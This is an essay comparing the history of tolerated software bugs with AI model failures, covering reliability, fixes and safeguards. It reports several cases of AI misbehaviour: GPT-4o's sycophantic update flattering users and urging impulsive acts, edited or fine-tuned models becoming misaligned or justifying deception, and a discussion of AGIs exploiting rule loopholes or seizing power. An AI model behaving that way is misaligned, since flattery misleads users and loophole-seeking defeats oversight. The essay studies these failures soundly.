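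Others thought the pessimism was excessive. J. N. Buxton said that 99% of computers worked tolerably well and that he was concerned about the rest, such as the automated air traffic control that Europe urgently needed. Hastings, who worked with about fourteen OS/360 installations, said their users seemed reasonably satisfied. Perlis asked, "Is bad software that important to society?" Hellige (2006) argues that the organisers greatly exaggerated the crisis and then offered their own solutions to it.

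Even the pessimists were talking mostly about large and novel systems, and they had a point about those. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, Brian Randell, who co-edited the conference report, wrote that packaged software, an industry that did not exist in 1968, had done very well. He added that some large systems built for a single customer still had much the same problems as before.

### Why software worked without proof

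The British computer scientist Tony Hoare had spent much of his career on methods for proving mathematically that a program is correct. In the 1970s, such proofs looked like the only way to build much bigger systems. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) recalls estimates that professional programmers left one to ten errors in every thousand lines they delivered. A million-line program would then have 1,000 to 10,000 errors, any of which could in principle make the whole program fail.

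Hardly anyone proved their programs correct, yet telephone exchanges were soon running on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of changes a year. Hoare cites a count by Donald MacKenzie in which only about ten of several thousand computer-related deaths came from software errors. That figure looks low, since it cannot include the 28 American soldiers who died in 1991 after a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a missile. Adding them would still leave the total far below what people had feared. Kuhn (1997) also supports Hoare, finding that software errors caused 2% of the American telephone network's downtime, while overloads caused 44%.

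Part of Hoare's explanation is good engineering. Senior designers reviewed specifications before anyone wrote code. Testers used a failed test to find out what was wrong with a team's methods, as a factory does when it stops the production line to trace a defect. But most programmers just fixed each bug they found and carried on, and Hoare wondered why that worked. He compared it to fighting mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite instead of draining the swamp. Swatting would work if there were two kinds of mosquito, one that bites at once and a far more numerous kind that hardly ever bites.

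Software might have both kinds of bug because people use even general-purpose programs in very repetitive ways. In normal operation, a large system runs less than 20% of its code. Once programmers have fixed the errors in the code that customers use most, customers rarely run the rest. Hoare said that an error found at that stage would often not recur for 5,000 years. If a hundred such errors turn up each year, the program must contain about half a million. Even if programmers corrected each one as it appeared, they would need a thousand years to cut the error rate by a fifth, so he thought supplier and customer were both better off leaving them alone.

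Programmers also designed systems to keep working despite the errors that remained. They checked for conditions that should never arise, ignored implausible messages and made the system restart quickly after a failure. Some telephone exchanges ran programs that inspected the system's records and reset any suspicious entry to a safe value. This lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months, though it occasionally caused a call to be lost. Hoare noted that the same technique would be a very bad idea in air traffic control.

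His division of bugs into two kinds was a conjecture that he wanted somebody to test. His broader observation still held about twenty years later, when Cook found that systems had become far larger and that formal proof remained uncommon.

### Adams's study of IBM faults

Some of the best evidence for Hoare's conjecture already existed. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of the faults customers had met in the company's large software products. Most fault records do not show how much people used the software, so nobody can calculate a fault rate from them. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) explains that IBM had this information because it charged customers for machine use.

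Adams estimated how long one customer would have to run a program, on average, before encountering each fault. About a third of the faults would take around 5,000 years to appear, while the most troublesome would appear every year or two. Linger, in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, puts the spread at about four orders of magnitude. He also cites Cobb and Mills's *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, which reports that fewer than 3% of errors cause nearly two-thirds of the failures users report.

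An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults. Twenty of them each cause a failure every two years, and the other 980 each cause one every 200 years. The customer sees about 15 failures a year, ten of them from the first twenty faults. Fixing those twenty would prevent two-thirds of the failures, while fixing twenty of the others would prevent less than 1%.

Fixes can also do harm, because programmers sometimes introduce new faults in them. Suppose a customer installs fixes for 100 faults, each of which would cause a failure once in 5,000 years. Over ten years, those faults would have caused an average of 0.2 failures in total. If just one of the fixes introduced a fault that caused a failure once a year, the customer would have ten failures instead. Adams concluded that most of the benefit came from removing a relatively small number of frequent faults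 early in a product's life, and that after that a typical customer should install a fix only when a fault had caused a problem.

Testers usually tried to exercise as much of the code as possible. Linger concluded that if they ran the program as customers would, they would tend to find the most frequent faults first. He reports that this is more than 20 times as effective as the usual approach at lengthening the time between failures. He worked for the IBM centre that promoted the method, so the figure may be too high, but the reasoning follows directly from Adams's data.

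Adams's advice made sense for a single customer who ran into faults by accident. But a fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one computer appears about 200 times a year across a million of them. Attackers also look for faults deliberately, and once they find a sequence of inputs that opens a computer to intruders, they can use it however rarely it comes up in ordinary use.

### "Worse is better"

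Releasing a program that its designers know to be second-rate goes further than leaving rare bugs alone. In *The Rise of Worse is Better*, Gabriel argues that the second-rate program often beats a better one. He worked for Lucid, which sold tools for Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers. He wanted to explain why Lisp was losing to the C language and the Unix operating system, which he considered cruder.

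Lisp's designers followed what Gabriel calls the MIT approach, in which a design has to be correct, consistent and complete even if that makes it hard to build. The Unix designers followed the "New Jersey" approach, in which keeping the program simple comes first and it is "slightly better to be simple than correct". Gabriel tells of an MIT programmer who asked how Unix handled an interruption during a long operation. In the MIT solution, the system backed out of the operation and restarted it automatically afterwards, which was complicated to program. Unix sometimes just returned an error code, and the application's programmer had to check for it and try again.

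Simple programs were easy to adapt to small, slow computers, and at any time half the world's computers are smaller or slower than the median. Unix and C gave people 50% to 80% of what they wanted, so they spread widely, and their users learned to expect less. Because there were so many users, many programmers worked on improvements until the software was almost as good as the rival that had aimed for perfection. Meanwhile, the rival's developers were still spending 80% of their effort on the last 20% of the job.

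Gabriel's account describes a single contest, and the result had other causes too, such as AT&T licensing Unix cheaply to universities. Gabriel had doubts about the essay himself. In *Worse is Better is Worse*, written under the pseudonym Bourbaki, he replied that it had been "dangerously wrong" to publish it. He also set a condition that people tend to forget: the first version has to be basically good. He didn't think C met that condition as a language for AI.

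Choosing a simpler language moved work from the people who built C to everyone who used it. C lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it unless the programmer takes care to prevent this, and attackers exploit the lapses. Some of the harm came decades later. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory errors of this sort.

### Patches and disclaimers

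The internet made it much cheaper to repair a program after its release. A car maker that finds a fault has to recall the cars, but a software company can send a fix to every customer overnight. Microsoft launched Windows Update in 1998 and began releasing its security fixes on a monthly schedule in 2003. Fixes only work if people install them. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread around the world within minutes through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier.

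Software companies also arranged not to pay for most of the damage their bugs caused. Under American commercial law, goods come with an implied promise that they are fit for their ordinary purpose, but a seller can disclaim that promise by marking them "as is". Software licences routinely did so, and limited any compensation to the price of the program. In 1993, a bug in a program for preparing bids made the construction firm M. A. Mortenson's offer for a hospital contract $1.95 million too low. Timberline, which made the program, already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington State nevertheless upheld the licence, which limited Mortenson's claim to what it had paid for the software.

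Courts did not enforce every such clause. When a population estimate from faulty software cost the English city of St Albans more than £1 million, judges refused to let the supplier, ICL, limit its liability to £100,000. Suing over physical injury was also easier than suing over lost money. But most customers usually bore the loss from a bug themselves. Hoare observed that error rates in other industries had dropped dramatically once whoever made the errors had to pay for them. Software companies had avoided that pressure, so the number of bugs in their products does not show how many their customers would have chosen to accept.

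### Therac-25 and the Pentium

Public tolerance of software bugs had limits, and the Therac-25 exceeded them. This radiotherapy machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993. One fault appeared only if the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The machine could then fire its powerful beam without the equipment that should have spread it out. Beginners typed too slowly to trigger the fault, so it emerged as operators became faster.

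An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same fault as the Therac-25, but mechanical and electrical safety devices stopped the beam before it could hurt anybody. The manufacturer left those devices off the Therac-25 because it trusted the software. When hospitals reported injuries, it told them that the machine could not have given an overdose. Operators had become used to error messages, which could appear dozens of times a day and usually meant nothing serious. Under pressure from regulators, the company eventually corrected the software and added independent safety devices. The devices mattered more than the corrections because nobody could be sure that the software had no other bugs.

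The Pentium fault killed nobody, and by Adams's reasoning it was hardly worth repairing. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found that Intel's new processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly, because Intel had left five entries out of a table in the chip. Intel calculated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years, and at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed one. IBM, which was developing a competing chip, estimated that some users would encounter it every 24 days, and stopped selling its Pentium computers. In December Intel gave in and offered a replacement to anyone who asked, taking a charge of $475 million.

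People accepted thousands of bugs in Windows but rejected the flaw in Intel's chip, partly because a crash is annoying but obvious, while a wrong digit in a long calculation can go unnoticed. Intel also could not correct the chip itself over the internet, and customers could demand a new one, which was harder for buyers of software sold "as is". The expected harm was tiny by Intel's estimate and, for most people, by IBM's, so customers evidently also cared about being able to trust an answer without checking it.

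### Aircraft software and the billion-hour standard

Aviation regulators decided in advance that bugs could not be left for customers to find. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli show that testing cannot establish that software meets the regulators' limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

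Butler and Finelli's argument is mostly arithmetic. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the average wait for a failure is 1/λ hours. If λ is one in a billion, the average wait is a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of testing on one computer. With 10,000 computers, it would still take 11 years on average to see a single failure, and confidence in the rate would require several failures. Airliner computers are too expensive to test in such numbers, and Butler and Finelli say that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Some of their examples use a standard ten times as strict, which makes all these times ten times longer.

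They then consider two possible shortcuts. One is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input dropped from 98% to less than 0.1% after programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the stricter standard. But by then the bugs would be so rare that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

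The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring how often versions fail together would take as long as testing a single program, because that rate also has to be extremely low. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the system was hundreds of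 times safer than it was.

Aviation authorities regulate how companies develop and check software instead of asking for the impossible measurement. Their main software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. For example, developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Independent staff must carry out many of the checks. This approach is close to Hoare's view that a test of a program is really a test of the people and methods that produced it, but it is far too expensive for most software.

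Butler and Finelli predicted that, without a major change in methods, disasters would almost certainly become more frequent. In airline flying, serious accidents instead became rarer as aircraft came to depend more on software. So a system can be extremely reliable even though nobody could have demonstrated it beforehand. There have been terrible exceptions, however. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of a false reading from one sensor, and 346 people died. The code followed its specification, which was wrong. Authorities grounded the 737 MAX around the world, and American regulators kept it from carrying passengers for 20 months.

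### Horizon and the people who could not contest a bug

A bug in accounting software is normally tolerable. In 1999, the Post Office in Britain began introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by ICL and its parent company Fujitsu, at its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office required them to make up any shortfall. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. In 2015, for instance, a sub-postmaster in the Scottish village of Dalmellington tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen appeared to freeze, so she kept pressing the key. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, which made her branch appear to be missing £24,000.

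People in her position had little chance of proving the computer was wrong. The Post Office told many who complained that nobody else was having problems. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but most defendants never saw it. Since 1999, courts in England and Wales had presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. More than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Some went to prison, and many lost their homes or savings. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

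The Post Office argued that Horizon was reliable, and over millions of monthly accounts it usually was, but a court can infer very little from that about the accounts that end in a prosecution. Suppose a bug creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000, and theft creates a real one equally often. The system is then right about 99.99% of honest accounts, but half the people it implicates are innocent. Sub-postmaster Alan Bates led 555 claimants in a case against the Post Office, and in 2019 the judge found that the original Horizon had not been "remotely robust". In 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds of the convictions.

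Horizon's bugs were no worse than those in much other business software. They led to a catastrophe because the organisation that chose the system lost little when it failed, while the people who bore the losses could neither inspect it nor refuse to use it. For about twenty years, Horizon's faults seemed tolerable to everyone.

### CrowdStrike and the cost of identical copies

Adams and Hoare could treat software failures as isolated events, such as a crash or a lost call. But on 19 July 2024, a single fault stopped about 8.5 million Windows computers at almost the same time. The security company CrowdStrike had sent its customers a routine update to the rules for spotting attacks. A component of its software was designed to read 21 items of data for one kind of rule but received only 20. It tried to read the missing item from memory it wasn't allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

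The mismatch had been there for months without doing harm, because no earlier rule had used the 21st item. CrowdStrike had not tested a rule that did. The bug was like Hoare's gentle mosquitoes until an update triggered it in every copy at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the affected computers crashed each time they restarted and so could not download the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies alone had lost $5.4 billion.

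Fast online updates had made bugs easier to live with, but the CrowdStrike outage was caused by one of these updates. It affected less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but these belonged disproportionately to organisations that other people depended on. CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages from then on, so that a faulty one could be caught after crashing only a few machines. Customers kept using its products. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta limited what it owed.

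### More known flaws and new laws in 2026

AI has since become very good at finding the obscure faults that Adams thought it best to leave alone. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that the year's count of newly recorded vulnerabilities (bugs an attacker could use) had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than it had fixed in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026).

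Most of these flaws were already there, so a higher count does not mean that software has become worse. VulnCheck finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them, which resembles Adams's finding that a few faults cause most of the damage. But at that rate, twice as many flaws would mean twice as many attacks to prepare for, and nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will exploit. The old advice to wait until a fault causes trouble is now dangerous for any computer connected to the internet. Adams's warning about faulty fixes still applies, and companies have many more fixes to test.

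European law is moving some of the cost back to manufacturers. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent, and a court may presume the defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company cannot exclude this liability in its licence terms. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, and it exempts free software developed outside any business.

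It does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. It would therefore exclude Mortenson's underpriced bid, Delta's cancelled flights, and the money that sub-postmasters paid to cover imaginary shortfalls. The old disclaimers will still matter for most office software.

A second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, deals with prevention. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours of learning about it. Most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027, when companies will have to design digital products with security in mind, provide security updates for at least five years in most cases, and sell nothing with a known exploitable vulnerability. Even this law does not require software to be free of bugs, but companies must look for the dangerous ones and deal with them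 promptly.

### The conditions for tolerating bugs

People accepted bugs most readily when ordinary use rarely triggered them, when users could see that something had gone wrong, and when restarting the program or installing a fix could undo the damage. A word processor that crashes once a month meets all three conditions if it saves its user's work. The Pentium's error was rare, but users couldn't see when it happened. The Therac-25's fault was also rare, but its manufacturer could deny it at first, and no later fix could help the patient. CrowdStrike's failure was obvious to everyone, but it hit so many machines at once that recovery took days.

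Society accepted imperfect software even where a failure could kill. Engineers added safeguards that did not depend on the software, or spent heavily on checking how people had written it. This supports the view that useful AI will be used despite its faults. It also suggests that the most dangerous uses will need expensive protection first. The Therac-25 shows the danger of removing that protection because the software has seemed to work.

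Other bugs survived because the people they hurt had no say. Mortenson had signed away its claim, and the sub-postmasters could not see the evidence. Counting such cases as acceptance would make the history look more reassuring than it is. Companies may well be able to sell faulty AI on the same terms, but the public would have the same reasons to tolerate its mistakes only if those mistakes were as rare, visible and easy to correct as ordinary bugs.

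## Whether machine-learning failures are like software bugs

The history of software is a good guide to AI only if AI systems fail in similar ways. In *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (2025), Boyd Kane argues that they don't. The public has learned that bugs can be disastrous and that programmers can fix them, and Kane thinks the second lesson is wrong for systems like ChatGPT. A manager who believes it will expect some expert to find and fix the faulty line of code, and AI to become steadily more dependable as the fixes accumulate.

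Some programmers reply that Kane makes ordinary software sound too orderly. In their experience, nobody fully understands a large program either. A small bug can take weeks to isolate, and they never find the cause of some rare ones. It is therefore more useful to ask, for each kind of system, whether developers can find a fault, reproduce it, fix it without breaking something else, deliver the fix to everyone, and say what the system should have done instead.

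### An ordinary bug and its patch

Heartbleed was a simple programming error in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic, but its consequences were unusually serious. One computer can check that another is still connected by sending it a short message, stating the message's length and asking for the same message back. OpenSSL did not verify that the stated length was correct. If an attacker sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000, the server returned that byte along with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords.

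Neel Mehta of Google reported the bug on 1 April 2014. Anyone could reproduce it by sending the same malformed message to a server running the affected version of OpenSSL. The cause was a missing comparison in a few lines of code. The published standard for these messages already required computers to discard any message whose stated length was too large, so OpenSSL's behavior was clearly wrong. Its developers added the missing check and released a new version on 7 April. Installing it everywhere took much longer, and nearly three years later a search still found about 200,000 vulnerable devices.

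### The withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

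The usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

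Willison (2025), a programmer, likened OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. The steps were similar: users complained, engineers found a quick workaround, and the company restored service and added a test. But OpenSSL's developers corrected the faulty version, while OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI's explanation was also much vaguer. The OpenSSL bug was a missing comparison, whereas OpenAI named several changes, each of which "may have played a part".

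### Finding the cause

Kane thinks such vagueness is unavoidable. A large program might have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which a team can read. One popular set of training data has about 11 trillion words, which one person would need about 85,000 years to read. Bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of a large share of the data, so there is no single faulty item to find. According to Kane, developers can only make good guesses and train the model again.

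That is too pessimistic, as another fault showed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Investigators later noticed that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The investigators compared training outputs with and without the creatures, and found that the reward signal for nerdiness favoured those with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The habit had also spread to responses in other styles, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training examples.

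So developers can sometimes trace a fault to its source, though here it took them about four months and they used statistics instead of reading code. They removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it showed an even stronger preference for goblins than GPT-5.4. A software team would have copied the correction into the new version. OpenAI instead instructed GPT-5.5 to suppress the goblins in Codex, its programming tool, which left the underlying fault in place. It also published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

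### Random output and unpredictable failure

Kane also contrasts software that does the same thing every time with models that do not. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the program running it then picks one at random using those probabilities. Developers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, although small numerical differences between runs on a busy server may remain. Ordinary software can behave randomly too. For example, when two parts of a program run at the same time, a bug might appear only if one happens to finish first.

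Randomness is different from unpredictability. With its randomness switched off, a model would give the same wrong answer to the same prompt every time, but nobody could list in advance the prompts it would get wrong. Kane points out that adding a question mark or dropping a capital letter can change the answer. A random process, on the other hand, can be very predictable overall. If a model has a 2% chance of failing on each of a million similar requests, it will fail about 20,000 times, give or take a few hundred, and an insurer could set a price for that. The insurer's main risk would be that next month's requests might be different.

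Randomness does little to stop developers from reproducing a failure if they have saved the prompt, because they can run it a thousand times and count how often the model fails. Working out which other prompts would cause the same failure is much harder.

### Whether a fix damages something else

Programmers also break things when they fix bugs, as Adams warned, but they can usually find out which parts of a program use the lines they are changing. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many unrelated answers.

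The effect is clear in experiments on knowledge editing, in which researchers alter some of a model's weights to replace one fact with another. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten such edits to a small Llama model. After an edit concerning Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model often ignored the question and wrote about Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. It was also more willing to justify harm and deception. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change. However, a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter showed only mild side effects.

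Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. Each layer of a network turns its input into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of directions. From one input to the next, the point moves a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. If *s* is the typical movement along a direction and an edit shifts the point by *c*, the relative disturbance is

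*R* = |*c*| / *s*.

A shift of 0.1 is 1% of a typical movement of 10, but ten times a typical movement of 0.01. In one layer of a Llama model, the largest typical movement was more than 100 million times the smallest. If successive edits push the same way, their combined disturbance grows in proportion to their number. Ren and colleagues present this theory as a hypothesis that further experiments could refute.

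In tests, most editing methods collapsed after many edits. With AlphaEdit, the main exception, one model recalled 69% of the new facts but reasoned correctly from them only 9% of the time. Letting the model look up new facts in a separate store, with its weights unchanged, worked better than any method that changed the weights.

Newer methods seem to do less damage. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that substantially preserves a model's general abilities through up to 20,000 edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) kept a model within 2% of its original scores on three language tests after 500 edits, while two older methods reduced the scores almost to zero after 100.

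However, good test scores can hide damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) describes 1,000 edits made with a method that left the score on a standard knowledge test unchanged to four decimal places. Yet editing made models worse at choosing between their own memory and a passage that contradicted it. For the quarter of these choices in which a model was most confident, Anand puts the error rate at 21.7% before editing and 34.2% after.

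Companies more often correct a model's behaviour with further training, which can also have strange effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites experiments by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on questions unrelated to code. Training on outdated names for birds gave a model other nineteenth-century habits.

Some side effects are closer to the GPT-4o case. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that models trained to sound warmer became less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. When *Nature* published the study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) reported that the warm versions of five models were up to 30% less accurate than the originals and 40% more likely to validate false beliefs.

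Further training does not always cause such damage. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), researchers repeatedly rejected a model's work, which made it misbehave more. They then tried several kinds of extra training, all of which reduced the misbehaviour, one by 16 percentage points. Only two made the model react less badly to rejection itself, but those two also made it worse at correcting errors.

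### The same fault in every copy

A hosted model is easier to repair than ordinary software in one respect. OpenSSL's developers had to wait for other people to install their patch, while OpenAI restored the old GPT‑4o for everyone in about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But OpenAI had rolled out the flattering version almost as quickly, and a company that lets people download a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

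All copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same faults. Suppose 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding a new tax rule. About ten will get it wrong, and almost certainly fewer than 30. If an office instead uses 1,000 copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model misunderstands the rule, the expected number of errors is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised in 2021 the concern that when many institutions use the same model, they lose the benefit of having many decision-makers.

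Random output makes the copies' errors a little less alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested models on 50 forecasting questions. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that they always failed together. If *N* forecasters have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

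*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4, and since the formula can never exceed 1/*ρ*, even a million copies would be worth less than 1.5. Ten different models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.40, would be worth about 2.2. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such results depend on what one expects independent models to do. If some questions are simply harder than others, even unrelated forecasters will tend to miss the same ones.

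Ordinary software also comes in identical copies, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. But companies can use identical copies of an AI for judgements that many different people used to make, and those people would not all have made the same mistake.

### Specifications and high-reliability engineering

Kane says that programmers can build software to meet a specification, while AI developers cannot guarantee that a model will never, for example, tell a user to commit a crime. OpenAI did have a written specification for GPT-4o, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section against sycophancy. So OpenAI could see that the April update broke the rules, just as OpenSSL's developers could see that their program did. But nobody can turn a rule against flattery into a comparison of two numbers, as a programmer can with the rule about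 message lengths, so OpenAI has to judge samples of the model's answers.

Engineers who build equipment that must not fail need much more than a written rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) describes reliability engineering as a mixture of statistics, accident investigation, failure analysis, risk assessment and maintenance planning. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to be a physicist at an engineering firm, considers whether these methods could work for AGI. He was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thought AI safety researchers were foolish to reject other fields' practices and who wanted hundreds of pages specifying how AI should behave.

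According to Byrnes, the methods require engineers to:

1. know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters, and what temperatures, loads and attacks it will face;
2. understand the parts well enough to calculate how the whole will perform, including when a part fails;
3. test the parts, then larger assemblies, then the complete device, and compare detailed measurements with their calculations;
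4. check every step of construction and investigate faults and near misses.

In such a test, an unexpected reading is a warning even if the device works, because it means the engineers have misunderstood something. Byrnes's former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe this way, and it worked the first time it entered the sun's outer atmosphere, where they could not have tested it. OpenAI had no comparable calculation for GPT-4o, so when its testers felt that something was off, it could check their impression only against the scores.

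Byrnes thinks AGI could not meet even the first requirement. If a company wanted an AGI to do what Jeff Bezos did, the company could not specify the work, because in 1994 nobody, including Bezos, knew how to run a cloud computing business. An AGI would be valuable because it could work out what to do. Yet Byrnes also thinks something like these methods is essential, because people may not get to correct a mistake the first time AGIs have a chance to seize power. He admits he does not know how to resolve this, and suspects that the specification would have to describe an AGI's motives instead of its actions.

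Byrnes argues that if a specification listed what an AGI must not do, starting with breaking the law, a clever AGI would find loopholes in the letter of any such list. If developers could make it follow the spirit of the rules, they could just tell it not to do bad things, and 300 pages of rules would add nothing.

One reader of Byrnes's post replied that engineers could aim for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as making a model resist some kinds of attack 99.99% of the time, just as car makers make cars safer without solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under ten kilometres an hour and then driving it fast in cold rain. A model may be extremely consistent in tests but not robust when conditions change.

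How much this matters depends on whether anyone can keep the conditions the same. A company can restrict a model that reads invoices to documents like the ones in its tests and send anything unusual to a clerk, but it cannot do the same for an AGI meant to invent new businesses. Restricting the inputs could therefore make many useful products dependable, but it does not address Byrnes's worry about AGI.

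### Which conditions for tolerating bugs carry over

People put up with ordinary software bugs partly because normal use rarely triggers them. The same is true of faults in AI that does repetitive work. But people constantly ask a general chatbot for new things, so they keep running into faults nobody has seen before.

Machine-learning failures can be harder to notice than a software crash, which interrupts the user. Users may even enjoy a failure such as flattery, and the people in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering version of its model that the company soon withdrew. Failures are easier to see when a model writes a program that won't run or a proof that a checker rejects.

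Returning to an earlier model is often easy, but it does not undo the bad advice people have already taken. A lasting repair is harder than in most software, because the new training may damage something that no test covers. This makes Adams's advice to leave rare faults alone until they cause trouble more tempting with AI, even though it leaves users exposed to those faults. Ordinary programs also improve because each release keeps the corrections from the one before. A company that trains a new model from scratch can reuse its tests and corrected data, but it has to check again that the old faults are gone.

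Safeguards that do not depend on the software carry over best from ordinary software to machine learning. If a purchasing agent tries to order 4,000 chairs, a spending limit at the bank will block the order, even if no one can explain why the agent placed it. Engineers can specify such a limit exactly and test it like any other simple program.

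## Whether reliability has risen with capability

Faults that are hard to repair would matter less if each new model had fewer of them. Average test scores have risen quickly, but an average doesn't show whether a model succeeds every time on the tasks it can do, or whether it recognises the ones it can't. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured both in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Reliability rose only a little over that period, despite a steep rise in accuracy.

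### How the Princeton team tested the models

The team used two existing tests, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps, and people usually get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent handles simulated airline customers' requests to change or cancel bookings. It has to follow the airline's rules, and the test checks whether the booking database ends up correct. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

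Every agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then varied the conditions:

- They had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, imitating hurried users who abbreviate and make typing errors. One version of a question about the population of Paris ends with "latest census pls".
- They gave each tool call a 20% chance of running into a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
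- They changed the format of the data, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

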